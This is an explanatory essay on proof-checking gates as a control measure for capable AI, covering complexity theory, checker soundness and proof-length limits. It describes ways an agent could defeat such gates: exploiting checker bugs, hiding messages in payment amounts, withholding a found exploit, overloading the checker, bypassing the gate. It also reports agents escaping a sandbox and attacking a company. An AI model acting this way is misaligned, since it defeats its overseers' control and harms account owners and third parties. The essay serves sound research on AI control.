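# Can checking an AI's proofs be independent of how capable the AI is?

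## What it means to demand a proof before an AI acts

One proposal for controlling very capable AI systems would let a system act only when it supplies a mathematical proof that the action is safe. A short program checks the proof, and the action goes ahead only if every step is correct. People have to trust the checking program and the statement that the AI had to prove, but they don't have to trust the AI or follow the reasoning that led it to its plan.

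The idea draws on the old observation that finding a mathematical proof can take years, while a simple program can check a finished one line by line. An AI far more capable than its overseers could therefore find the proofs, and the overseers could check them with a program they can read in full. The proposal depends on this division of labour still working as the AI becomes more capable.

The proofs in question are *formal proofs*, which are stricter than the ones in textbooks. A formal proof is a finite list of lines in an artificial language with an exact grammar. Each line is either a starting assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. A *checker* is a program that compares each line with those rules, which takes no insight into the subject. Writing such lists by hand is tedious, so mathematicians and engineers use a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Isabelle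 or Metamath, which helps them build the proof and keeps track of what remains to prove. Most of a typical proof assistant is there for convenience. Only a small part, the *kernel*, performs the final check, so if the kernel is correct, a mistake elsewhere in the program can waste a user's time but cannot let a false theorem through.

### A payment that needs a proof

Suppose an AI system manages an account that holds 500, and the owner wants the balance never to fall below 300. We call the AI the *agent*, meaning the system that proposes to act and that nobody has reason to trust yet. The agent proposes to pay a bill of 120, and the bank charges a fee of at most 5.

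The *specification* is the owner's requirement in formal language: after the action, the balance is at least 300. A proof also needs a *world model*, a formal description of what the action may do. Here, the new balance equals the old balance minus the payment and the fee, the fee is between 0 and 5, and nothing else affects the account in the meantime. The specification and the world model together give the *obligation*, the exact statement that the agent must prove before this payment may run. In this case, the obligation is that 500 − 120 − fee is at least 300 for every fee from 0 to 5, which takes only a short proof.

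1. The fee is at most 5 (from the world model).
2. So the new balance is at least 500 − 120 − 5.
3. 500 − 120 − 5 = 375.
4. 375 is at least 300, so the new balance is at least 300.

A program called the *gate* holds the only password to the account. It runs the checker on these lines and then makes the payment. The most the agent could pay is 195. If the request had been for 196, a fee of 5 would have left 299, and no correct proof would have existed.

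The gate itself has to write the obligation, based on the payment it is about to make. Otherwise the agent could prove something about a payment of 120 and then send 400. The proof's guarantee also depends on the world model being accurate. If a standing order for another 100 goes out at the same moment, the account can end at 275 even though every line of the proof is correct.

### From untrusted code to untrusted AI

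George Necula, then a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out this arrangement in the 1990s for the more modest problem of safely running a program from an untrusted source. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that the code may read only certain parts of memory. The sender supplies the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Both sides compute a logical formula from the program, called the verification condition, which guarantees that the program obeys the policy if the formula is true. The sender needs the formula in order to prove it, and the receiver recomputes it to make sure that the proof is about the program that arrived. If someone tampers with the code or the proof on the way, the altered package either fails the check or still obeys the policy.

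The method worked on small programs. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tested it on packet filters, which pick out the network messages an application needs. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filter then ran without further safety checks, faster than filters that relied on older protections. A plain version of the checker's core took only a couple of pages of code.

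Necula relied on the "intuition" that checking a proof is much easier than producing one. He described the direct way of producing proofs as unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size, and put more hope in compilers that would generate the proof while translating the program. The policies were also modest and covered memory and data types, where a designer can write down exactly what counts as safe.

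*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who runs a company called Beneficial AI Research, extended the demand for proof from untrusted programs to untrusted AI. A proof is a string of symbols, and finding one may take enormous effort because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Checking a proof is much easier. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a Metamath checker that has 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They also argue that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. Under their rule, "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." People therefore need to understand the specification and the short checker, but they don't need to find, understand or check the proof themselves.

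To connect proofs with actions, Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before a drone flies or a DNA synthesiser runs. They expect the checks to add little overhead, since an operating system could remember which programs it has already checked. This suits code that is checked once and run many times, but it helps less when each new action needs a new proof.

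They also claim that no other route can guarantee control. Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they reason, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find that way. This inference seems too quick. One can in principle prove any true property of a finite system by checking every state, but the proof may be longer than any computer could store. If nobody can produce a proof, that may mean the property can be violated, or only that the proof is too long to write.

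*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the programme, and its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper defines a guaranteed safe AI system by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Its verifier both produces the guarantee and confirms that it holds. To separate these jobs, *prover* here means whoever produces the proof (the agent or a tool working for it), and *verifier* means any program, model or person that accepts or rejects a claim. A checker is one kind of verifier.

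Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale. World models range from none, through a machine-learned black-box simulator, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the gut feeling of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. The verifier's scale has ad hoc testing near the bottom, a sound bound on the probability of harm near the top, and a proof short enough for people to read above that. They think formal proofs don't need to reach the human-readable grade. They repeat the argument about a checker of a few hundred lines, and compare checking a proof to recognising a needle after someone else has searched the haystack.

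The paper acknowledges that the other two components are hard. Ensuring that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a formal definition of harm and a very detailed model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and they give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps should stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the plan has a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is about 37 per cent, even with a perfect proof checker.

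### Where the proposers stand now

In a November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) still said that a checker of 300 lines of Python would be enough. His main proposal was to stop planning to deploy the most powerful neural networks at all, and instead have them write ordinary software with proofs attached, which he calls vericoding. When people supplied only the specification, AI systems had by then produced verified code in 82 per cent of test cases in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. These figures measure how well AI can supply proofs, not how well a checker withstands an AI that is trying to fool it.

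Omohundro's 2025 essay *Regulating AGI* comes closest to requiring a proof for each action. It describes a contract that sits between the AI and any software, hardware or network the AI acts on, and that executes a proposed action if and only if the accompanying proof passes. The essay cites a Metamath checker of 708 lines, short enough for one person to read, and adds that the hardware running the check must also be secure.

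David Dalrymple's position has moved furthest, mostly for political reasons. Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funder ARIA that set out to show the approach working. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the programme dropped plans to fund its own machine-learning work, because ordinary frontier models were acquiring the needed skills anyway. Dalrymple then handed the programme to Nora Ammann, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, changes the aim again, on the grounds that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper" has become less likely. The programme now builds tools for verified software, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann notes that as AI takes over the proving, what people must trust is increasingly the specifications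 and the assumptions around them.

Dalrymple still thinks the technical scheme could work. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple described keeping a superintelligent system in a sealed container and giving it only problems with a single correct answer. The restriction is needed because a proof of safety leaves an agent free to choose among all the safe options, and the agent can exploit that freedom. For example, an agent that can choose the amount of a payment could pay 120.07 instead of 120.00 and pass a message in the pennies. Dalrymple would add about fifty tie-breaking rules until only one answer remained, and guesses that tasks that can be handled this way generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. Dalrymple no longer expects every powerful developer to adopt such a scheme, and instead sees proofs as useful for well-behaved AI systems that need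 to convince one another.

### Three kinds of independence

All these proposals assume that the checker is equally reliable however clever the prover is. To test that, we can define cleverness as *agent power*, which is how much an agent can search for and find. This includes better plans, shorter proofs, and false proofs that a faulty checker would accept.

A proof checker's *acceptance set* is all the pairs of statement and proof that it would accept. A stronger agent can find more of these pairs, but the set stays the same. If every statement in the set is true, Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no amount of intelligence can get a falsehood accepted. But a checker is a program, and programs have bugs. If a bug lets through a proof that 0 = 1, an agent can use ordinary logic to prove anything from it, including that a payment of 400 leaves at least 300 in the account. A weak agent might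 never find the bug, while a strong one might find it in an afternoon. AI systems did find flaws in working proof checkers in 2026.

"Independent of the agent's capability" can mean three things. First, it can mean that checking does not take more work as agents become more powerful. This is true for any given proof, since the checker does the same work whoever wrote it. But stronger agents will attempt bigger things, and Dalrymple expects the proofs behind them to be incomprehensibly complex. Second, it can mean that checking does not become less reliable as agents become more powerful, which depends on what the acceptance set contains. Third, it can mean that the verifier has a separate origin, so that it does not share the agent's source or its errors.

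A checker can have some of these properties without the others. A program that accepts everything takes little compute to run against any agent, but it is worthless. A checker that the agent wrote for itself might be flawless, but its users would have little reason to believe it. Tegmark and Omohundro require separate origin for the checker by banning AI-written ones. They relax that requirement for the specifications, which they want people to write with AI help, and even the best checker would not catch an error or a trick introduced there.

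### What the proposal has to assume

Spelled out, the claim that a short checker can hold back an agent of any power needs six premises.

1. Checking is cheap: the gate can get through a proof in the time and memory that it has.
2. Short enough proofs exist for the safe actions that people want the agent to take.
3. The checker's logic suffices: its axioms and rules are strong enough to prove those actions safe.
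4. The checker has no exploitable flaw, in its code or in the machine that runs it.
5. The proved statement captures safety, which requires a good specification and a world model that leaves out nothing that matters.
6. No action bypasses the gate. An agent with a second password to the account has no need of a proof. Designs that demand a proof for each action, such as Proof-Carrying Contracts, have to secure this in running software.

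These premises fail in different ways. If checking is slow, proofs are too long or the logic is too weak, the gate blocks safe actions. This makes the system less useful, and the owner notices at once because bills go unpaid. A flawed checker, a poor specification or a way around the gate lets through a harmful action, which may have a valid-looking proof on file and go unnoticed. Blocking safe actions can also lead to harmful ones getting through, because an owner tired of refusals has a strong reason to loosen the specification or let some payments skip the check.

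## Is checking easier than finding?

In everyday experience, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems need, has an exact version of this observation, but it guarantees less than the sudoku example suggests.

In this field a program counts as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. The class P contains every yes-or-no problem that a program can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains every problem for which each "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. In symbols, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial p and a polynomial-time program R such that, for every input x,

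x is a yes-instance ⇔ R(x, w) accepts for some string w of length at most p(|x|).

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone at Meta wants to know whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every set of 300. But given 300 names, a program can check whether they are all friends by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

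The definition requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. If Facebook has no such group, there may be no short certificate of that fact. The definition also doesn't imply that finding is hard. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can answer the question by itself can ignore the certificate.

The P versus NP question is whether finding is ever harder than checking in this sense, and it was still open in early December 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability at 96 per cent. He had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 when AI systems refuted a related conjecture, then raised it a point when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP on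 the same day in November.

The refuted conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerned 3-SAT, a standard NP problem. The task is to decide whether any setting of n true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so finding is less hard than most experts had assumed. This changes nothing in practice yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version of the algorithm amounts to trying every setting unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, too many for any computer to store.

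Settling P versus NP might matter just as little in practice. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. Even if P ≠ NP, programs could still solve all the cases people care about. A gate that checks proofs doesn't depend on the answer. If P = NP with a practical algorithm, checking a formal proof would take as little computation as before, and the owner could find short proofs without an AI. The owner may want a powerful prover because proofs are hard to find, but the check protects the owner regardless of that difficulty.

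Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP, with the proof as the certificate, as long as the time allowed grows with n as well as with the length of the statement. This is why P = NP would let people efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Without a limit on proof length, the problem is outside NP, because some short statements have only enormous proofs and no program can tell in every case whether a proof exists.

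### The objection from halting programs

The best-known criticism of the slogan "verification is easier than generation" is a very short post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Its argument has four steps.

1. People who have thought a lot about P versus NP often come away believing that verification is easier than generation.
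2. NP contains, roughly speaking, only problems whose solutions are easy to verify.
3. So P ≠ NP supports only a weaker claim: *among problems where verification is easy*, verification is easier than generation.
4. Elsewhere the order can reverse. Writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops, is trivial. Verifying that an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general.

The proof that no program can always determine whether another program halts goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D halts, D loops forever, and if H predicts that D loops, D halts. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

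Wentworth left the consequences for AI to the comments, where Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, was the first to reply. Christiano thought that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from ordinary work and has little to do with complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Christiano also thought that the halting example depends on borderline cases, and compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments. But anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, so the customer can ask for a taller one. In the same way, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic.

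Wentworth answered that sending things back works less well against an adversary, who looks for cases that will fool both the verifier and the person relying on it. He argued that peer review seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat, and that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm. Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice the exceptions, so seeing few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that people can look for them. He had looked at entries in the Underhanded C contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and laypeople could recognise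 the trick in those entries fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

Wentworth's argument is the stronger one for a gate. A meaningful chance of catching a cheat may be enough when a caught cheat loses a job or goes to prison, but not when one bad payment empties the account or the agent can keep trying without penalty. Another commenter raised the related problem that fixing flaws one at a time, as an AI points them out, never establishes that none are left.

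### Making the prover supply the certificate

The better reply to the halting example is that the writer of the program didn't supply a proof with it. As one commenter on Wentworth's post observed, "verification" can mean deciding whether a program computes a certain function, which is unsolvable in general, or deciding whether a given text is a *proof* that it does, which is easy.

A program might start from a whole number, repeatedly subtract 1, and stop at zero. Its author can attach a two-line argument that it will always stop: the number falls by 1 in every round, and the program stops before the number can fall below zero. A checker can confirm both lines without running the program. Similarly, anyone can pick two large primes and multiply them, but confirming that a huge number has exactly two prime factors is very hard with current methods. It becomes easy if whoever made the number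 also provides the factors.

The gate can therefore reject any program that arrives without a certificate, or with one that is wrong or too long to check, even though this will reject some programs that do halt. Turing's theorem rules out a verifier that answers correctly about every program, but the gate only needs to be right about the programs it accepts. Christiano's advice to send back unclear cases is also safer to follow with a formal checker than with a human reviewer. A human may accept a proof that looks clear but contains a mistake, and an adversary could exploit this. A formal checker tests only whether the proof follows the rules, though the checker itself may have a bug.

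Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, made a more technical point in defence of P versus NP. P and NP are classes of problems, and a problem can have many possible systems of certificates. Let S₁ be one such system, and let A be an algorithm that finds an S₁-certificate for x if there is one and outputs "nope" otherwise. Define a second system, S₂, in which the certificate is always empty and the verifier just runs A on x. Checking in S₂ is then no harder than finding in S₁. Kosoy concludes that verifying a given problem cannot be harder than generating if people may choose any sound and complete system of certificates. This is the easy half of the theory, that P lies inside NP. Such a verifier wouldn't help a gate much, because the gate would have to repeat the prover's entire search. The interesting half is the conjecture that for some problems checking is feasible while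 finding is infeasible under every system of certificates.

A similar result holds for software. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare discovering true assertions about a program with checking assertions that someone else has supplied. They formalize the popular belief that discovery is harder and prove it. They also prove that both tasks are subject to a version of Rice's theorem, the classic result that no program can decide interesting questions about the behaviour of all programs. An assertion alone can therefore still be too hard to check, so the prover also has to supply the steps that lead to it.

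Many everyday tasks have no certificate of this kind. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher has an answer key. With formal proofs, the prover does this preparation.

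In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argued that most real-world problems are outside NP. One example was choosing the fridge that best serves the buyer's own long-term values. Even if an AI supplied a purported proof that a certain fridge was best, Wentworth wouldn't be able to tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were right. A commenter replied that this isn't a computational problem, so complexity theory doesn't apply to it. That seems correct, but it doesn't help the buyer. A certificate shows that a formal statement is true, but somebody still has to write a statement that means what the buyer wants.

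Another comment there explains why producing something safe can be easier than verifying it. People who write their own code can stay within methods they understand, but a reviewer has to check whatever is submitted. A gate can restrict what it accepts. Many websites already do this, as a commenter on the earlier post noted. They reject raw HTML from users, because it is hard to verify as harmless, and accept a much simpler notation instead.

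The slogan is therefore false if it means that judging any object is easier than producing a good one. But if the prover has to supply a certificate in a fixed formal language and within a fixed length, a simple program can check it with little computation, however hard it was to find. This requirement makes the gate refuse some safe actions. Christiano's broader claim, that people can usually judge work they could not have done themselves, may also be right, but the mathematics doesn't settle it.

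### "Some witness exists" and "no violation exists"

Halting is in one respect easy to certify. If a program halts, its complete run shows that it does, even if the run is very long. No comparable run shows that a program never does anything harmful. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes this difference with standard notation from logic. Let R(a, w) be a check that a program can always complete, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer.

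- A Σ₁ ("sigma-one") statement has the form ∃w R(a, w), meaning that some w passes the check.
- A Π₁ ("pi-one") statement has the form ∀w R(a, w), meaning that every w passes the check.

A single successful w, called a *witness*, proves a Σ₁ statement. Successful cases don't prove a Π₁ statement, however many there are, unless they are known to be all the cases, because an unchecked case might fail.

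Safety is a Π₁ property. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, running on input x for s steps, has broken the specification. The program is unsafe if ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s), and a working attack is the witness. It is safe if ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s), which covers every input and every length of run, whereas a passed test covers only one of each. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a group of agents in an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents escaped by chaining together vulnerabilities that no test had covered, then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

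Testing every state of a real computer is infeasible, since just 300 bits of memory allow 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The same asymmetry also appears in bounded problems. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of checking that a plan contains no hidden message. Someone who finds a message can easily demonstrate it, but the plan itself doesn't make it easy to verify that there is none.

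A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases, usually by using an *invariant*. This is a property of the system's state that holds at the start, that every possible step preserves, and that rules out a violation. By induction on the number of steps, the property always holds, so no violation can occur.

Consider again the account that starts at 500 and must never fall below 300, and suppose now that a program handles an endless stream of payments. The bank charges a fee of at most 5 per payment, but takes it some time later. "The balance is at least 300" is what the owner wants, yet it fails as an invariant. If the balance is exactly 300 and one fee is outstanding, the next step can bring it down to 295. Something stronger does work. Let b be the balance and k the number of outstanding fees, and let the program allow a payment of m only if b − m − 5(k + 1) ≥ 300. The invariant is

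b − 5k ≥ 300.

At the start b is 500 and k is 0, so the invariant holds. After a payment the balance is b − m and there are k + 1 outstanding fees, and the program's test guarantees that the invariant still holds. When the bank collects a fee, b falls by at most 5 while 5k falls by exactly 5, so b − 5k cannot go down. Since k is never negative, the invariant implies that the balance is at least 300. This argument covers every possible sequence of payments and fees, assuming that nothing else changes the account. Checking the stronger invariant takes only arithmetic, even though it takes some ingenuity to think of.

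Requiring a proof therefore changes what the gate has to check. The claim "This program never breaks the rule" is Π₁, and no amount of testing can confirm it. The claim "There is a proof that this program never breaks the rule" is Σ₁, and the agent can establish it by supplying the proof. Some true safety statements have no proof from a given set of axioms, so the two claims aren't equivalent. But if the axioms are consistent, any safety statement they prove is true. Kang and Kim explain that if a proved safety statement were false, the program would break the rule on some particular input after some number of steps. Simple arithmetic can confirm any such case, so the axioms would prove both the safety statement and its negation.

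### What a better proposer can change

An AI system that proves theorems or searches for security holes typically works in a loop. A model proposes candidates, a program checks each one, and the loop keeps the ones that pass. Kang and Kim prove that, in general, no model is good enough to guarantee that there is nothing to find when the loop finds nothing. They call this result Proposer Independence.

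Let Y = {a : ∃w R(a, w)} be the set of problems that have an answer. The proposer is a computable function π, where π(a, k) is its k-th candidate for problem a, and b(a) is the number of candidates it may try. The loop H tests R(a, π(a, k)) for k = 1, 2, …, b(a). It outputs "yes" at the first success, and "no" if every candidate fails. Then:

- If H(a) = yes, a really is in Y, and the candidate that passed is the witness.
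- If no program can decide membership of Y, then H(a) = no for infinitely many a that are in Y.

The first part follows from the definition of the loop. For the second, suppose H gave a wrong "no" for only finitely many problems. Someone could list these exceptions in a table and have the program look there before answering. The corrected program would be right about every problem, so it would decide Y, which by assumption no program can do.

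The proof assumes only that the proposer is computable, so it applies equally to a program that tries all strings in alphabetical order and to a model trained on every proof ever written. The model will find more answers within the same budget, but it will still wrongly answer "no" on infinitely many problems. Removing the budget doesn't help. If the proposer eventually tries every candidate, the loop finds every answer that exists, but it runs forever on a problem that has none, and an observer cannot tell whether the search just needs more time.

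A gate relies on the loop's "yes". The payment goes ahead only if the agent finds a proof, so a wrong "no" delays the payment and inconveniences the owner. A company that tests its own software by searching for attacks relies on the "no" instead. It treats a failed search as a reason to use the system, so a wrong "no" leaves the company exposed.

The proposition has limits. "Infinitely many" errors may still be rare, or may concern problems nobody will ever pose. The result also doesn't apply where people know a computable bound on the search, as with proofs of at most n symbols. And Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, so they don't measure how much evidence a failed search provides. If a very capable AI spends a month attacking a system and fails to break it, that is surely some reason to trust the system more. It is a much weaker reason when the searcher is the untrusted agent,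 because it may have found a way in and not reported it.

### A fixed set of acceptable proofs

Proposer Independence takes for granted that the loop applies the right check. A gate runs an actual program, C, which may or may not do so. Write Acc(C) for its acceptance set, and Found(k) for the pairs of statement and proof in that set that an agent of power k manages to find. Then, for every k,

Found(k) ⊆ Acc(C).

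Making an agent more powerful enlarges Found(k) but doesn't change Acc(C). So if every statement in Acc(C) is true, no agent can get a false statement accepted. This holds even if the agent is deceptive, however it searches, and whether or not P equals NP. This is the strongest argument for the proposal, and it is sound, though limited.

The argument holds only if the acceptance set stays fixed. If the agent can rewrite the checker, or choose the axioms after seeing what it has to prove, it can get anything accepted. Kang and Kim therefore require people to fix the formal system before anyone chooses a statement to prove.

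Now suppose that Acc(C) contains one pair whose statement is false. The formula above still holds, but the owner is now safe only if the agent doesn't find that pair. Say one in every trillion candidates an agent generates would exploit the flaw. An agent that tries a thousand candidates a day has about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it each day. One that tries a billion a day will need about three years on average. An agent that can read the checker's source code and work out where the mistake is may need only a few tries. The same checker's reliability in use therefore varies greatly with the agent.

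For the same reason, a good record with honest users is weak evidence that a checker accepts only valid proofs. The checker may have handled a billion proofs from mathematicians without a mistake, but the mathematicians were not looking for inputs on which it fails. The claim that it accepts only valid proofs is itself a Π₁ statement about a program, as Kang and Kim point out, and a list of successes cannot establish it, just as tests cannot establish that a sandbox is secure.

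The owner still gains something from the exchange. Without proofs, the owner has to scrutinize a new Π₁ statement for every new program or action. Proofs move much of the risk into two statements that they all share, namely that the checker is sound and that the axioms are consistent. People can study these two statements for years, and can try to prove the checker correct or compare its results with those of an independently written one.

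Even a perfect acceptance set protects the owner only from false statements. A stronger agent also finds more true statements, and if the specification leaves out something that matters, some of them will be about harmful actions that meet the specification.

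## What it costs to check a proof

A checker has to read the whole proof, so even a fast checker takes a long time on a long enough proof. The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite takes time proportional to the proof's length, so if it checks a one-megabyte proof in a second, it takes about 17 minutes to check a one-gigabyte proof. For some other proof formats, the time can grow with the cube of the length, and with the same starting speed the one-gigabyte proof could take 32 years. Both kinds of checker run in polynomial time, but whether a gate can check proofs in a practical amount of time depends on how long the proofs are and what the checker does with each line.

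### The length of the shortest proof

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, studied proof length in the simplest kind of logic, where each variable is true or false and formulas join variables with "and", "or" and "not". A *tautology* is a formula that is true however its variables are set, such as "p or not p". One way to prove a tautology is to check every setting, but n variables have 2ⁿ settings. Cook and Reckhow asked whether some proof system always allows much shorter proofs.

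To cover every possible system, they defined a *proof system* for a set L of true statements as a function f that turns strings into members of L and has two properties:

- a program can compute f in polynomial time;
- every statement y in L equals f(x) for at least one string x.

If f(x) = y, then x is a proof of y. Ordinary logic fits this definition. If x is a correct proof, f outputs the statement it proves. Otherwise, f outputs some fixed tautology. The system is sound because f outputs only members of L, and complete because every member of L has a proof. The system is *polynomially bounded* if there is a polynomial p such that every y in L has a proof of length at most p(|y|).

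Their theorem connects such systems with coNP, the class of problems in which each "no" answer has a short certificate. Recognising tautologies is in coNP, because a single setting that makes the formula false shows that it isn't a tautology. The theorem is:

some proof system for the tautologies is polynomially bounded ⇔ NP = coNP.

If some proof system has a short proof of every tautology, then NP = coNP. Cook had shown earlier that a program can quickly translate any NP problem into the question of whether some formula fails to be a tautology. When the answer is "no", the formula is a tautology, and its short proof certifies that answer. So every NP problem has short certificates for both answers. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then every tautology has a short certificate, and the program that checks these certificates is a proof system with short proofs of every tautology.

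Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system for tautologies is polynomially bounded. If NP ≠ coNP, then no proof system for tautologies, conventional or not, is polynomially bounded. Nobody has proved that NP ≠ coNP, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

This bears on safety because a claim about a limited number of steps can be written as a tautology. Suppose the owner wants to know that no input makes a circuit break a rule within 50 steps. A program can write this as a formula with variables for the inputs and for the circuit's state after each step. The formula is a tautology exactly when the circuit obeys the rule for those 50 steps. If NP ≠ coNP, then in every proof system, the shortest proofs of some families of tautologies grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the formula. A more capable agent can't find shorter ones, because the length of the shortest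 proof depends only on the statement and the proof system.

The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and people may never want to run the programs that are hardest to prove safe. Engineers can also keep a proof short by building the program around a simple invariant, like the one for the account with delayed fees.

### Pigeons and holes

The same fact can have a short proof in one system and only enormous proofs in another. The standard example is the *pigeonhole principle*, that n + 1 pigeons cannot sit in n holes without two sharing a hole. An agent could easily need it, for instance to conclude that an account that made eleven payments in ten days made at least two on the same day.

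To express the principle in true-or-false variables, let p(i, j) mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. One group of conditions requires every pigeon to sit in some hole, and a second group forbids any two pigeons from sharing a hole. Eleven pigeons and ten holes give 110 variables and 561 conditions. The prover has to show that these conditions can't all hold.

*Resolution* is a proof system whose only rule infers "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". A checker for it can be very simple, and many programs that solve problems like 3-SAT build on it. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle must grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, n. If the shortest proof had 2ⁿ lines, doubling a gate's limit on proof length would let it accept a proof for only one more pigeon.

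People find the principle easy to prove. Suppose that n + 1 pigeons did fit in n holes. Send pigeon n + 1 away and close the last hole. If another pigeon was sitting in the last hole, move it to the hole that pigeon n + 1 has just left. Now n pigeons fit in n − 1 holes. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons in one hole without sharing, which is impossible. In symbols, the arrangement after the first round is

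q(i, j) = p(i, j) or (p(i, n) and p(n + 1, j)).

Cook and Reckhow described *extended Frege systems*, in which a proof may abbreviate a formula as a new variable. In these systems the pigeon argument has polynomial length. Without abbreviations, the proof has to write out each new variable in terms of three old ones, so after k rounds a single variable can expand into 3ᵏ occurrences of the original ones. A hundred holes take 99 rounds, and 3⁹⁹ is about 10⁴⁷. In 1987 Samuel Buss found a different argument, based on counting, that stays short without abbreviations.

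An owner who chose resolution because its checker is simple would therefore reject some ordinary reasoning. Lean and Metamath both allow definitions, which serve as abbreviations, and stronger axioms can shorten some proofs further.

### Short proofs that take a long time to check

Cook and Reckhow's definition requires a checker that runs in polynomial time. Lean's kernel has no such guarantee, because it evaluates programs while it checks. For example, a Lean proof that 2¹⁰ = 1024 can be the single word "rfl", short for reflexivity. The kernel then evaluates both sides of the equation and checks that they are the same.

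The theorem that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1 also has "rfl" as its proof, and the kernel confirms it by unfolding the definition of addition. In the *Lean Kernel Arena* discussion thread started by the Lean developer Breitner (2026), James Hanson noted that the exported version of this theorem, a file with everything a separate checker needs, is 572 lines long. Most of those lines are definitions.

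With evaluation, a proof that relies on a long calculation doesn't have to record every step, but the proof's length no longer limits the time and memory needed to check it. The expression 2^(2⁴⁰) has only a few symbols, yet a checker that wrote out its value in binary would need about 137 gigabytes. An agent could also submit a one-line proof that makes the kernel run a loop a trillion times. An agent that wanted to paralyse the gate could do this with an incorrect proof.

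In August 2026, Lean's developers partly fixed this problem. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the kernel now rejects whole numbers, and calculations with them, that would take more than 128 megabytes to represent. The limit is meant to stop adversarial inputs from using unlimited time and memory, and users can raise it for the rare proofs that need larger numbers. The default still allows numbers with more than 300 million digits, and it doesn't limit how many steps the kernel takes, so a proof can still make the kernel run a very long loop over small numbers.

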